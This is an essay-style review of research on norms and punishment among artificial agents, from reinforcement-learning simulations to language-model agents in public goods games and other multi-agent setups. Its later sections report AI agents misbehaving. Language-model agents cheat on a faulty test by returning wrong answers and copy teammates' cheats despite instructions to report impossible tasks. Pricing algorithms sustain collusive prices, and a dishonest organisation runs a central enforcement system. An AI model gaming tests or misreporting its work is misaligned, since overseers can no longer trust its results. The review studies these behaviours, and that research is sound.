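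Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, lists two temptations, greed and fear, at least one of which is present in any social dilemma. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with them, and fear means that exploiting one another gives a higher payoff than being the only cooperator. The platform has both, since a lone litterer gets 5.95 instead of 5 and a lone tidy passenger gets 0.05 instead of 1.

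### Silly rules and practice in punishing

Societies enforce many rules that seem to benefit nobody, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such rules could help a group learn to enforce the rules that matter. PNAS published a fuller version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

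In the simulation, eight agents at a time wander around a small grid and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and they grow back fast enough that agents don't have to compete. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the berries it eats are worth only 1 point each, and nothing on the screen shows that it is ill. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is unlikely to learn which one harmed it.

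Agents can also fire a beam at one another. A hit takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the shooter. The researchers compared worlds with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both that berry and a harmless one. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view, but not in its own. Hitting a marked agent gives the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark.

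A poisoned agent harms only itself, so this isn't a free-rider problem. Punishment helps because the penalty follows the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects do. An agent gains at most 4 points by eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if it is punished, so eating one stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 percent.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo. Groups with this taboo eventually earned more than groups without taboos, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. Groups with an additional, pointless taboo earned still more for part of their training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, this further advantage was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for testing ten periods. The comparison used 15 populations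 of 12 agents for each set of taboos.

The extra taboo seems to help by giving agents more offenders to practise punishing early in training. Agents first learn to stop hitting unmarked agents, which only loses them points. Then they get better at hitting marked ones, and after that they start to avoid taboo berries, because others now reliably punish violations. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one, even though twice as many colours were forbidden.

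To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers copied them at 20 points during training and put each copy in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with one taboo, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

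### When an extra rule should not help

A pointless rule makes agents pass up a good berry, and punishment lowers the group's total score. Each hit on a marked agent lowers it by 20 points, because the target loses 35 and the shooter gains 15, and a hit on an unmarked agent lowers it by 55. Once agents have learned to enforce and obey the important rule, further practice adds little, which may be why the gain in earnings appeared only in the middle of training.

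The extra taboo should also help less where agents can easily discover the harm for themselves. In their 2020 version, Köster and colleagues varied the number of berry colours, the delay before the poison took effect and the number of agents. The taboo tended to help more with more colours, a longer delay or more agents, but none of these trends was steady. The benefit was greatest with eight agents, the number in the standard world.

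An extra rule should also help only if agents can apply what they learn from enforcing one rule to another. In this world they almost certainly can, because every offender gets the same mark, whichever taboo it broke. People don't have such marks, so although practice in objecting to loud phone calls might make a passenger bolder about litter, the passenger would still have to recognise littering as a violation.

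The designers decided which berries were taboo and supplied the reward for punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that punishment would evolve. Without the 35-point reward, the shooter would lose 20 points with every hit, and the second-order free-rider problem would return.

### An agent that learns what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, took away the list of taboos. Their agents have to infer from one another's sanctions what the group disapproves of. The design, called the Classifier Norm Model, works as follows:

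1. Whenever an agent has another agent within range of its beam, it either fires or holds its fire. The model counts firing as disapproval and holding fire as approval.
2. All agents receive a record of every such decision, including what the agent that made it could see just beforehand.
3. Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that the group would disapprove.
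4. An agent that fires receives a bonus, α, if its classifier puts that probability at 50 percent or more, and pays a penalty, β, if the probability is lower. Holding fire brings neither.
5. The agent learns to maximise its reward from the game plus these bonuses and minus these penalties.
6. After a fixed number of steps, the classifier stops learning, but the agent's behaviour can still change.

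The bonus works much like a metanorm, because an agent that leaves the punishing to others does not receive it. But no other agent has to enforce the bonus.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry patches, which they can replant in red, green or blue. A patch ripens faster the more patches there are of its colour, so a field of a single colour yields about three times as much as an even mixture. But half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one, with 1 point for any other colour. Agents also earn points for eating berries but none for planting them, so each does better if the others do the planting.

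In the second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples, which grow faster when the agents clean up mainly one of two kinds of pollution. They have to settle on the same kind, and enough of them have to clean it up.

In both games, agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and can turn grey after eating, so free riders are easy to spot. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes it from the game for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Agents also have a selfish reason to fire, since a frozen rival can't eat the nearest berry.

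### Different groups, different norms

The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm, A3C, but without the built-in bonus for punishing in line with the classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the Classifier Norm Model, the most common berry colour took up more than half the patches on average, and agents earned more than the baseline in both games. These earnings include losses from punishment but exclude the bonus. The agents fired about as often as the baseline agents in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the gains came from agents using punishment differently.

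Groups settled on different colours, and some settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and fire at those that don't, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus then reinforces it.

By a rough calculation, a blue norm is more than twice as good as an even mixture of colours but a third worse than a red or green norm. The calculation assumes that agents eat whatever berries they come across, and it ignores the effort of planting and the losses from punishment. If a single-colour field yields one unit of berries, an even mixture yields a third of a unit, worth 4/3 points per unit on average, for a total of 0.44 points. An all-blue field gives 1 point, and an all-red or all-green field gives 1.5. The blue norm is a mild case of the principle that punishment can sustain "anything else". Vinitsky and colleagues concede that in some games their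 agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

They also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, using ten runs of the cleaning game for each test. When the classifier never stopped learning, earnings rose sharply and then fell. This may be because once nobody breaks a rule, the record contains no new examples of anyone being punished for it, and the classifier forgets what it learned. Another possible reason is that stray shots at cooperative agents train the classifier to recommend punishing them. Stopping the classifier's learning prevents the decline, but then the agents' idea of what the group disapproves of can't adapt to new circumstances. Henrich and Boyd's model has a related difficulty, because a newcomer to a well-behaved group seldom sees anyone enforce its norms.

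Agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves did better than the baseline but worse than agents with access to the full public record. Making the penalty equal to the bonus, instead of twice as large, reduced earnings only slightly.

The colours make the agents' task much easier. The classifier looks at a single still image, so it can recognise only violations that leave a visible trace on the offender. Littering leaves no such trace once the litterer has walked away from the cup. Agents can also learn to manipulate the colours. In an earlier version of the berry game, they rapidly replanted berries to avoid being mistaken for free riders, so the designers had to change the colour rule.

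### Messages, emotions and hints

People usually have milder ways to object than the beam. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) compared penalties with milder reactions in a simulated pandemic. In each simulation, 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, moved between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. A norm required agents with symptoms to stay out of public places, and healthy agents could force violators into quarantine.

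In one society nobody reacted to violations, and in another the only reaction was quarantine. Three others replaced nearly half of the quarantines with something milder:

- a message stating the rule and the penalty for breaking it
- an expressed emotion, which the designers treated as a small immediate reward or loss
- a hint, which had the same immediate effect as an emotion but which the receiver also treated as a warning of a possible penalty

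The table gives averages over 20 runs once behaviour had settled.

| | No reaction | Quarantine only | With messages | With emotions | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46% | 78% | 76% | 67% | 98% |
| Dead | 41% | 20% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Vaccinated | 82% | 37% | 35% | 33% | 94% |
| Infected agents who stayed at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Messages did about as well as the quarantines they replaced, which would be an advantage wherever penalties are burdensome. Only hints did better than quarantines, and emotions did worse. Hints differed from emotions only in the warning, which suggests that a mild reaction works well if the receiver takes it as a sign of worse to come. The study doesn't show that mild reactions are better than penalties in general.

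Even that conclusion is shaky, because vaccination probably accounts for much of the difference in deaths. Infected agents stayed at home at nearly the same rate in all four societies with sanctions, but the vaccination rate was 94 percent in the society with hints and below 40 percent in the other three. The norm also barred agents with symptoms from the clinic, and agents mistook healthy peers for ill ones a fifth of the time. The risk of quarantine may therefore have discouraged vaccination, but that would not explain why vaccination was so common with hints.

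Tzeng and colleagues also assumed that every signal was honest and that agents could interpret it. People's mild reactions are often less clear, as when passengers in Cologne refused to help a litterer pick up some books.

### What the agents did not have to learn

Some researchers program norms and sanctions directly into agents, leaving none of the norms to be learned. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language for doing this. In one example, an agent called Bob must fine an agent called Alice for missing a deadline, and the system removes Bob if he fails to do so within two seconds. A metanorm therefore takes only a few lines of code, provided that someone controls the system and can write it in.

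In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), agents learn which job to do but don't choose whether to punish. A table of rules fixes how much an agent in each job must give to or take from agents in every other job. The simulation changes the table at random and keeps changes that raise the group's average payoff, minus a deduction for each additional rule. The resulting rules reward agents for doing necessary jobs that would otherwise earn too little. Yaman and colleagues note that because sanctioning is involuntary, the right table could make agents learn any behaviour.

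| Study | What the designers supplied | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The taboos, the marks on offenders and the reward for punishing them | How to hit offenders and which berries to avoid |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The public record, the colours and the bonus for punishing in line with the group | What the group disapproves of, whom to punish, and what to plant or clean |
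| Tzeng and colleagues | The norm, the frequency of each reaction and its effect on the receiver | Where to go, including whether to stay at home or get vaccinated |
| Yaman and colleagues | Compulsory enforcement and the selection of rules that benefit the group | Which job to do |

None of these studies shows agents learning to punish for the group's benefit without a built-in incentive. This may not matter to designers of artificial agents, who can add the incentive themselves. But the simulations don't explain why people take on the burden of punishing to uphold norms, though anger may be their motive.

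### Later work and a harder test

Later studies added reputation, which lets agents respond to others' past behavior. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), learning agents chose their partners and could punish as third parties. Cooperation was highest when they could see reputations while playing but not while deciding whom to punish. Seeing reputations when deciding whom to punish made punishment less just and let defection flourish. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets agents learn how to assign reputations themselves.

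*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can work out an unfamiliar norm. The newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place with 5 to 9 other agents, all subject to the same hidden rule. The rule is one of 50 arbitrary ones, similar to Köster and colleagues' silly rule, about such things as which door to use or how to queue. A red X, visible to everyone, appears on any agent that breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete two errands in new situations without breaking the rule.

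Two versions of an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, trained for a million steps on each rule, succeeded in only 8.0 and 12.7 percent of trials, and in 2.0 percent when the floor plan was new. One of them completed all its errands when violations and collisions carried no penalties, but only 11 percent when they did. Perhaps it learned to avoid penalties by doing very little. These agents had no classifier for predicting disapproval, and Köster and colleagues' agents trained for about a billion steps, so the results are not evidence against either earlier design. The results also don't show whether extra rules help a group, because the other agents in NormGym follow scripts and never learn.

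Three of the seven language models tested did better than the reinforcement-learning agents. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent. The other four, all smaller models, did worse than the agents, succeeding in at most 3.3 percent. Human participants reached 88 percent, but that figure counts only the best performance on each rule. When given the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its success rate to 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was inferring the rule rather than following it.

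The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. Most human participants said they had relied at least partly on watching others. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. It then saw other agents break this rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised its conclusion only after it was penalized itself.

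## Language-model agents that can punish, and the design of sanctions for them

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A researcher can therefore describe a game to it in a few paragraphs and ask for a move, without the long training that reinforcement-learning agents need. The model's training text almost certainly included a great deal about free riders, fines and even public goods games. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether agents built on these models will give something up to punish one another, and whether groups do better when their members can punish.

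### Punishment in a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. In each of 12 rounds, the computer paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The richer half then moved on to the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. The experiment ran for ten generations.

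In another version, donors could also spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version five times with each model:

| Model | Encounters in which the donor punished | Effect of punishment on agents' final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

The Claude agents did better when they could punish, but they hardly did so, punishing about four times in roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The threat alone may have raised cooperation, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But luck could also explain the gain, because Claude's results varied widely between runs. Without punishment, cooperation took hold in the three runs where first-generation agents gave away at least half of their units on average, and failed in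 the two where they gave slightly less. Donors could also punish without spending any units by giving nothing, much as passengers in Cologne withheld help, so the option to spend units on punishment may have added little.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds and couldn't talk to each other. Punishments and rewards worked as in the original.

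Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer out of 20.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% at the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
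| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
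| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

All the reasoning models contributed less than any of the others, and o1-mini and o1-preview often became free riders. o1-mini's written reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could sanction it. But it isn't clear that reasoning itself caused the low contributions, because o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. The high-effort figures for o3-mini come from a single run, as do the figures for o1-preview.

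More reasoning made o3-mini agents earn less. If nobody punishes, average earnings are 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, because rewards only move tokens between members. At high reasoning effort, the agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens without punishment but earned 37.0, so punishment apparently destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent per round, compared with about 4 for Llama. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most, even though it contributed 5 tokens less than Llama.

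Every model preferred rewards to punishment, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that the models understand deterrence. Rewards alone did not sustain cooperation among Gürerk's participants, so perhaps Llama and GPT-4o would have contributed without rewards and gave them only as a courtesy.

### When the punishment stage doesn't help

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that a punishment stage slightly lowered contributions at every model size. Teo used the game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities and tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, measured by number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The table gives average contributions in the last of ten rounds, out of 20 tokens. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each additional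 token it contributed.

| Parameters | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

For comparison, Teo cites a rise from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens in human experiments. Three of the models punished generous players most, and only the largest mainly punished low contributors. This looks like the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, but revenge can't explain it, because agents punished in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next, and two of the three models already targeted high contributors in the first round. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

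Teo's design may explain part of the result. The published prompts for the contribution decision never mention punishment. If agents in the punishment condition received the same prompts, they could not have contributed more out of fear of being punished. Fehr and Gächter's participants did so even before anyone had been punished. Teo's software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

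Two papers from November 2026 found that punishment did help. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a five-round game in which, without punishment, contributions fell from 46 percent of what agents had to zero. With punishment, they rose from 49 to 56 percent and stayed there, although agents punished only at the start. Last-round contributions were higher with punishment in every repeated run.

The other paper, *Avalon-M1* (2026), tested a model during training that rewarded it for its group's collective result. Without punishment, the model's average contribution reached 81 percent after 100 training steps, fell to 31 percent after 150 and only partly recovered. With a punishment stage, it stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout. A punishment stage may therefore matter most when a model has become less cooperative, but nobody would notice that change while the stage was in place.

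These newer results also come from different prompts and training than Teo's, so they don't show that newer models in general use punishment better. There is some evidence that newer models respond strongly to how others treat them. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. The emotions a partner expressed made no overall difference.

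### Voting on a norm

In all these games, the prompt gave agents the rules for calculating their payoffs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) hid those rules, so agents had to learn from experience how fishing affected a shared lake. In each round, agents decided how hard to fish and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They also saw how some of the others had fared, then proposed a norm in plain language and voted on which proposal to adopt. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved or after 50 rounds.

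Where fish multiplied quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents usually lasted about 30. Because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, this result is further evidence that reasoning doesn't always undermine cooperation. The DeepSeek-R1 agents kept adjusting how much fishing their norms allowed, whereas the GPT-4o agents barely changed theirs.

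Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design. Groups that could neither vote nor see others' results lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Seeing results without voting raised this only to 17.6 rounds, while voting without seeing results raised it to 27.1. Agents that saw others' results may have copied whoever had just caught the most, even though large catches deplete the lake. The researchers removed punishment only from a simpler simulation with fixed rules, where the lake then emptied faster, so the experiment doesn't show how much punishment helped the language models.

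### How cheating spreads

Agents that work together also see one another break rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what they learn from this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

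Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the programs instead of relying on the tests approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Rejection was a weak sanction. In the experiments with automatic labels, it did not distinguish cheating from honest work, because honest programs also failed the faulty test and were rejected.

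The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and left all the work unlabelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

Vaid compares these results with the littering studies, because an accepted cheat shows both what teammates do and what the system approves of. But the record of a cheat may also teach an agent how to pass an impossible test, whereas people already know how to litter. Norms and learning probably both played a part, since agents copied an accepted cheat more often than a rejected one, but many copied the cheat even when it had not been approved.

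Models, including newer ones, differed greatly in how much a teammate's cheating influenced them. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Norms or familiar games?

A model trained on text about public goods games might contribute or free ride because it recognises the game, not in response to the other players. Teo found signs of this. The largest Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as textbook game theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model almost always kept contributing as before, although the same theory implies that it should keep all its tokens. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response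 that suits the type of game and does not reason about the specific situation. Larger models may reason about it, since Teo cites a benchmark in which leading models stopped cooperating in the last round.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm:

1. The agents come to behave alike.
2. The shared behaviour disappears if they lose the means to reward or punish one another, unless they have already internalised it.
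3. Other groups that start in similar conditions can settle on different behaviour.

Teo's agents fail the second test because they contributed at least as much without punishment. The agents in *Avalon-M1* come closer to passing it, since late in training they contributed far less without punishment. For the third test, Anagnou and Salge give the example of pricing algorithms. In 1,000 identical simulations, these algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars, but they settled on different prices each time. By this definition high prices are a norm, so sanctions among artificial agents can evidently also sustain norms that harm people, in this case customers.

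Passing the tests would not show what an agent treats as a loss. Anagnou and Salge point out that tokens matter to agents in these games because the researchers describe the payoffs and often tell the agents to maximise them. Outside the laboratory an agent may have no score, and what it treats as a loss depends on its instructions and training. Recognition can't account for everything, though, because the best model in NormGym still followed the hidden rules in more than half of the trials, even though those rules were arbitrary.

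Human sanctions work partly through anger, fear and shame. *Outraged AI* (2025) had language models act as third parties in a punishment game and report their emotions, and concluded that these emotions influenced the models' decisions more than the cost of punishing did. But a model can write an angry sentence without having anything like anger. It can also apologise for a violation and then repeat it, so Anagnou and Salge recommend judging a sanction by what agents do afterwards.

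Sanctions may well fail to change an agent's behaviour. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of agents, all running on Grok, that could steal, attack one another and set buildings on fire. Victims could report crimes, and the town sanctioned the offenders, but sanctioned agents behaved as before. In one set of runs, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. A single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in those runs, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary agents, but it suggests that a penalty can't easily override an agent's instructions.

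### Who should be able to sanction?

Peer punishment works well among people in some cities and badly in others, where players often punish cooperators. Language models vary too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly punished, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that everyone became poorer. People hold back from punishing because they fear retaliation, and an agent without that fear might punish far too often. If all the agents are copies of one model, they may all punish the same wrong target, whereas a human group usually contains people who disagree.

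Agents don't seem inclined to set up peer punishment. In 30 separate runs in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules they should live by. They often proposed penalties, but always ones for an overseer or the system to impose, rather than ones an agent would impose on another at a loss to itself.

An alternative is to make violations impossible. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared eight sets of rules in a market where 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. The options included costly sanctions, complaints, public reputations and binding contracts. The best was mediation, in which agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that carried it out. The most effective attack the researchers devised reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3 percent.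 Hyland-Wood and colleagues recorded no crimes when their software checked every action and refused the forbidden ones, blocking 341 in 18 runs. They had designed the software they were testing, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

Prevention works only for violations that a program can recognise, and someone has to control the program. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in a game where a single leader can fine the other agents but can't be fined. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) lets agents elect managers who punish. People may accept artificial enforcers in some roles. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people don't object when a model responds to another player's offer on someone's behalf and enforces fairness.

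### What should other agents see?

Orange labels on dumped rubbish bags made Dutch residents dump less, even though the fine stayed the same. Similarly, in Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents read in the record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. Two-thirds still cheated, perhaps because they could still see how the cheat worked. It might be better to show the violation and the penalty but hide the method. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

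Agents also need to know how others have behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only the recipient's last donation, Claude agents cooperated less and the Gemini agents' early gains disappeared.

Visibility can also affect the punishers. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people punished a selfish player 64.8 percent of the time when others could see the punishment and 48.9 percent when they could not. These agents were built to imitate humans, so an agent built for office work might not punish more when watched. Among people, revealing who punished also invites retaliation, and in the simulated town, offenders retaliated against the agents that had reported them. This is a reason to publish the sanction without naming the agent that requested it.

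### Should agents talk first?

Of the features Alsobay and colleagues varied, a chat window did the most to make punishment beneficial for people. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with language models, varying chat and punishment together across hundreds of games. Ng and Shen's agents could always talk, so their study doesn't show what talking added. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that communication helps agents cooperate, and its games include one with a punishment stage. Gupta and colleagues' results on voting also suggest that communication helps.

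Warnings seem to work better before a cheat has succeeded. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 with two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Agents should therefore discuss the rules before anyone gets away with breaking them.

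People who agree on a rule may feel ashamed to break it in front of the others, whereas an agent may treat the agreement as just more text to weigh against its instructions. Ng and Shen describe agents' promises as easy to make and impossible to verify, so they added formal rules to the conversation.

### How should penalties grow?

Communities that manage a pasture or fishery well often begin with a small fine and raise it for repeat offenders. Ng and Shen's comparison included a set of rules with escalating penalties but no version of those rules with fixed penalties, so it doesn't show whether escalation helps.

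A small first penalty works because the offender remembers it and expects a heavier one next time, but an agent may start each task with no memory of the last one. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. The rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. If the effect of a bad example is mostly lost when a new agent takes over, the effect of a penalty might be too. The record of past offences would then have to be kept outside the agent and attached to whoever runs it, or an offender could escape a heavier penalty by starting a new copy.

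Agents might also treat a small fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa may have done, and they can calculate more exactly whether it is worth paying. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research on human crime showing that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. They made detection more certain by keeping a signed record of every action, which proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent when only witnesses could confirm them. In four of five pairs of runs, fewer crimes occurred with the record, but the main offender kept committing them.

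### How can wrongful sanctions be corrected?

In Trentino, villagers could take a disputed fine to a local court. Agents may need a similar way to dispute punishments, even if they never retaliate. Teo's agents didn't retaliate, but several of them punished the wrong players from the start. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by other researchers in which agents had to be bold and vengeful. In two of its ten runs, nearly everyone cheated and agents that punished cheating were punished themselves, so a metanorm can protect violators.

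Appeals offer little protection if whoever hears them is dishonest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations and let one of them run the central system dishonestly. That organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tactics led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

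The victims kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed expelling an agent from the dishonest organisation, though the rules allowed it. People treated this way would probably get angry and organise or leave. Designers can't count on agents to do the same, so someone outside the system should check its decisions.

### Should punishers be paid?

In Alam and Rai's experiments, paying third parties to punish made people share less, unless the rules barred punishing the innocent. None of the language-model experiments paid agents for each punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents in the group with sanctions 20 tokens to spend on sanctioning others, but agents kept whatever they didn't spend, so punishing still left them with fewer tokens.

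People reacted badly to paid punishers partly because the payment made them doubt the punishers' motives. Language-model agents may not consider motives, in which case payment would do less harm. Payment may also be unnecessary, because a designer can instruct a language-model agent to enforce a rule, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents in Köster and colleagues' simulation had to earn points for doing so.

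Paying agents to enforce norms could still give them a reason to report violations that never happened, since they would earn something for every sanction. Vaid's results show how readily some agents exploit a faulty check. Designers who pay for enforcement could pay only for sanctions that an independent check has confirmed.
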